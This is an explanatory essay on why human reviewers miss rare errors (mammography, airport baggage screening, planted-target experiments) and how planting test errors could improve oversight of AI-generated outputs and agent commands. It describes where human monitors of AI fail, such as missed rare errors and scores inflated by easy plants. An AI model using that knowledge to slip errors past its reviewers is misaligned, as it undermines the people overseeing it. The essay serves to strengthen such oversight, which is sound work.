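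People's thresholds move in the same direction, even though they don't calculate likelihood ratios. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished.

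Reviewers may also miss rare errors because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. A reviewer whose mind has wandered may never see the evidence, so a lower threshold for flagging errors wouldn't help her.

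### Mammograms at work and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether rarity affects experts in their normal work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

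The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed at work, so those seven were clearly visible. False alarms were less common at work (20% versus 27%), as expected with a higher threshold, but the difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. But interruptions and a backlog on a normal working day could have caused some of the misses in the clinic. Testing the high cancer rate in the clinic would be a cleaner experiment, but it is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

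### A trial that changed the reading order

A much larger trial seems at first to contradict this result. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, suspected that readers become less vigilant towards the end of a batch. If both readers used the same order, they would then be least alert for the same women. The researchers therefore randomised batches covering nearly 1.2 million women, with the second reader using either the same order as the first or the reverse.

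Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Changing the order had no decline in detection to correct, because individual readers were as likely to detect cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first. The rate at which they recalled women for more tests did fall, from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, later added cancers found within three years of screening and looked at runs of up to 200 women without a break. The readers sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, but the share of cancers they detected still did not fall. A Norwegian study the paper cites found a small decline of about 5% over the first 100 cases.

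The English trial is compatible with the low-prevalence effect, which differs from a vigilance decrement in that it depends on how rare the targets are rather than how long a person has been watching. Cancer was equally rare whichever order the readers used, so the trial can't show whether they would have found a larger share of cancers if cancer had been common.

The kind of task matters too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, which observers miss if they aren't looking, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An AI-written report also stays on the screen, but watching an agent work in real time is more like a radar operator's job. Regular breaks may therefore help someone watching an agent more than someone reading reports, though breaks won't make errors less rare in either task.

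### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that screeners might never see one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a four-step process that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

1. The software projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon onto the image of a passenger's bag.
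2. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, as with any other bag.
3. The software gives the screener feedback on the projected threat.
4. The system records the share of projected threats that each screener detects. At many airports, those who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. The 2024 paper by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mentions an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons. The figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but a projected weapon may be easier to find than one somebody has tried to hide.

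Some projections also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lie on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those onto bags. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, and their scores would then overstate how well they detect real threats.

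### Whether planted targets improve detection

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier laboratory work from 2007 in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. Detection of rare targets improved only with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms.

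In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays, and the researchers added 50 displays that always contained one, with feedback after each. With these additions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms.

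But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one letter, students got no better at finding the other. They got slightly better at finding a letter when it made up 20% of the planted targets. But in a later experiment with the same 80/20 split, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been due to chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain the difference. A reviewer who keeps finding planted errors in test results may likewise get better at checking test results but no better at noticing omissions.

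Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested two ways of using the same amount of work. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images with planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. When the targets were blurred discs resembling tumours, people with planted targets seemed to find more of the real ones, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. They were no better at distinguishing targets from non-targets, so the planted targets had mainly lowered their threshold for reporting one. The experiment had only 14 initial observers, none of them radiologists, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

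The two results may differ because a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it, while a blurred disc is still hard to judge. AI output contains both kinds of error. A wrong date is obvious once the reviewer compares it with the chart, so planting wrong dates might improve detection with few extra false alarms. Planting questionable treatment recommendations could lead the reviewer to challenge many sound ones.

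Becker's students benefited from planted targets even without feedback, although feedback seemed to help with the letter that appeared less often. But Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people received feedback on every item. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An organisation should therefore probably give reviewers immediate feedback on planted errors, but not tell them they were correct after every routine approval.

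Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that didn't. Much of the performance data is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the benefit is.

### Tests with reviewers of AI output

Researchers have planted errors in AI output to measure how well people check it. Anthropic, for example, planted dangerous commands. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and were about as likely to notice an omission as a factual mistake. But no published trial seems to have tested whether regularly planting errors helps people catch more of an AI system's real ones.

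The closest evidence comes from people who label data used to build AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error, but it didn't reduce misses in one condition where 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote will miss about 65%.

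*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with planted errors in which the reviewer was an AI model, so it provides little evidence about human reviewers. But its errors are good models for planted test cases because they look plausible until someone checks the source. In short briefs on companies' quarterly results, the researchers replaced a correct figure with one from an earlier period or another company, or swapped two digits.

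### A week with 42 planted errors

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs in a week, and ten contain real errors. To raise the prevalence of errors from 1% to 5%, an organisation has to add about 42 faulty outputs (1,000 × 0.04/0.95). In general, raising the prevalence from *p* to *t* among *N* outputs takes *N*(*t* − *p*)/(1 − *t*) added faulty outputs.

| Prevalence of errors | Planted outputs | Extra reading, at two minutes each | Threshold with equal costs |
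|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | None | 99 |
| 5% | 42 | 1 hour 24 minutes | 19 |
| 10% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9 |
| 50% | 980 | 32 hours 40 minutes | 1 |

Adding enough test cases to match the 50% prevalence of the mammogram session would nearly double her work. Reaching 5% would add about 17 minutes a day. The organisation could avoid most of this extra work by planting errors in outputs she already has to read, but it would then have to remove them before people use the documents.

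The plants also give a rough estimate of her detection rate. If she catches 80% of the 42, the 95% confidence interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/42), or roughly 68% to 92%. A fall from 80% one week to 70% the next could easily be due to chance. Four weeks of plants would narrow the interval to between 74% and 86%.

The organisation can use the share of planted errors a reviewer catches to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she catches 80% of the plants and finds eight real errors, there were probably about ten, so she missed about two. This only works if the plants are as hard to find as the real errors. If the plants are easier and she finds only five of the ten real errors, the same calculation gives a total of about six, so the organisation thinks she missed one when she missed five.

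Planted cases leave the AI's own error rate at 1%. If they improve detection, they do so partly by making the reviewer act as if the rate were 5%. If she weighs misses and false alarms equally, her threshold would then fall from 99 to 19, much as if she had decided that a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, she would catch about three of the ten real errors instead of one, but raise about seven false alarms instead of at most one. That is worthwhile if resolving a false alarm takes a minute, but not if each one keeps a patient in hospital another night.

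Scoring reviewers only on the planted errors they catch could increase false alarms. A reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score, and one who fears compulsory retraining has a reason to flag more outputs. The organisation therefore also needs to count how often reviewers flag sound outputs.

### Removing the plants

In the example, the reviewer misses about eight of the 42 planted errors and approves them. If those errors were in real discharge summaries, they could reach patients.

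Evans and colleagues avoided this danger by giving each inserted mammogram a fictitious name, number and medical history, and blocking it from official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal result. Fictitious cases are easy to delete afterwards, but they take work to prepare. A reviewer who looks up a planted summary and finds no matching chart will know it is a test.

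With a real document, the software could plant the error in a copy and keep the original. Once the reviewer responds, it should immediately tell her which error was planted, so that she doesn't phone a ward about a nonexistent test result. It would then release the original with any corrections she made to the rest of the text. Planting errors in an agent's commands is simpler, because the software can change the text on the screen without changing the command itself, as Anthropic did in its test.

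The organisation also needs a list of every planted error, kept where reviewers can't see it. Otherwise somebody may later count those errors as the AI's own, or use the faulty copies to train the next version.
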